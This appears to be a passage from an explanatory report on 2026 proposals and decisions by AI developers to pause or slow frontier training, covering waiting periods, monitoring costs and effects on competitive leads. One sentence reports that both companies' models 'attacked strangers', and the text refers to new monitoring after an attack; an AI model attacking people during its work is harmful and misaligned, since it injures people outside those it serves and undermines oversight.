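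A 14-day wait won't slow capability research much. If each new model makes that research 25% faster than the last, researchers who use the old model for another 14 days lose 3.5 days' work at the old speed. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 15 to 22.5 days' work, which would matter if new models arrived every few months. A similar rule from the AI Futures Project would make them use models at least nine months old. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research.

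A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which slows progress, this limit could allow very rapid progress until AI approached it, so it does little to address the concern that safety is already falling behind.

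Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to Amodei's essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy makes no sense. The company competes at the frontier so that rivals will copy its good practices, but that also encourages them to race. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them isn't worth encouraging a race. In 2026, OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, which gives some support to Anthropic's strategy, but both companies' models still attacked strangers, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's objection.

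### Length, cost and lead

OpenAI had stopped RL training of its newest models for about 25 of the 73 days between July 20, when it discovered the Hugging Face attack, and October 1, though some other work continued throughout. The longest planned stop to a training run is Anthropic's, at six weeks or more, which is still short compared with the 12 months in Gan's safest plan.

The companies have published few figures on what this cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the July attack, and a spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, adding about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly.

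The slowdown was less noticeable to customers. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9. Investors were also calm. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's November announcement, though a stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares.

No company appears to have lost a lead because of the summer pauses. Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in September, after OpenAI had stopped and restarted. Anthropic had paused some of its own training at about the same time, so neither company could gain much on the other. They had no agreement to slow down, but each did so after similar accidents. The summer is therefore a poor test of what happens to a company that stops alone.

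The delay to Anthropic's next model is a better test because no other developer has announced a matching delay, but its effect won't show until 2027. The effect on the American lead over China will probably be too small to measure. If a complete halt by all American developers shortens the lead by half a month for each month it lasts, a six-week halt would shorten it by about three weeks, and this is only a partial halt by one company.

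The best evidence that a company can lose its lead by being cautious comes from Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He has an interest in showing that his company makes sacrifices, and nobody outside it has measured the loss. But the claim is plausible, because four months is longer than the usual gap between the leading American developers.
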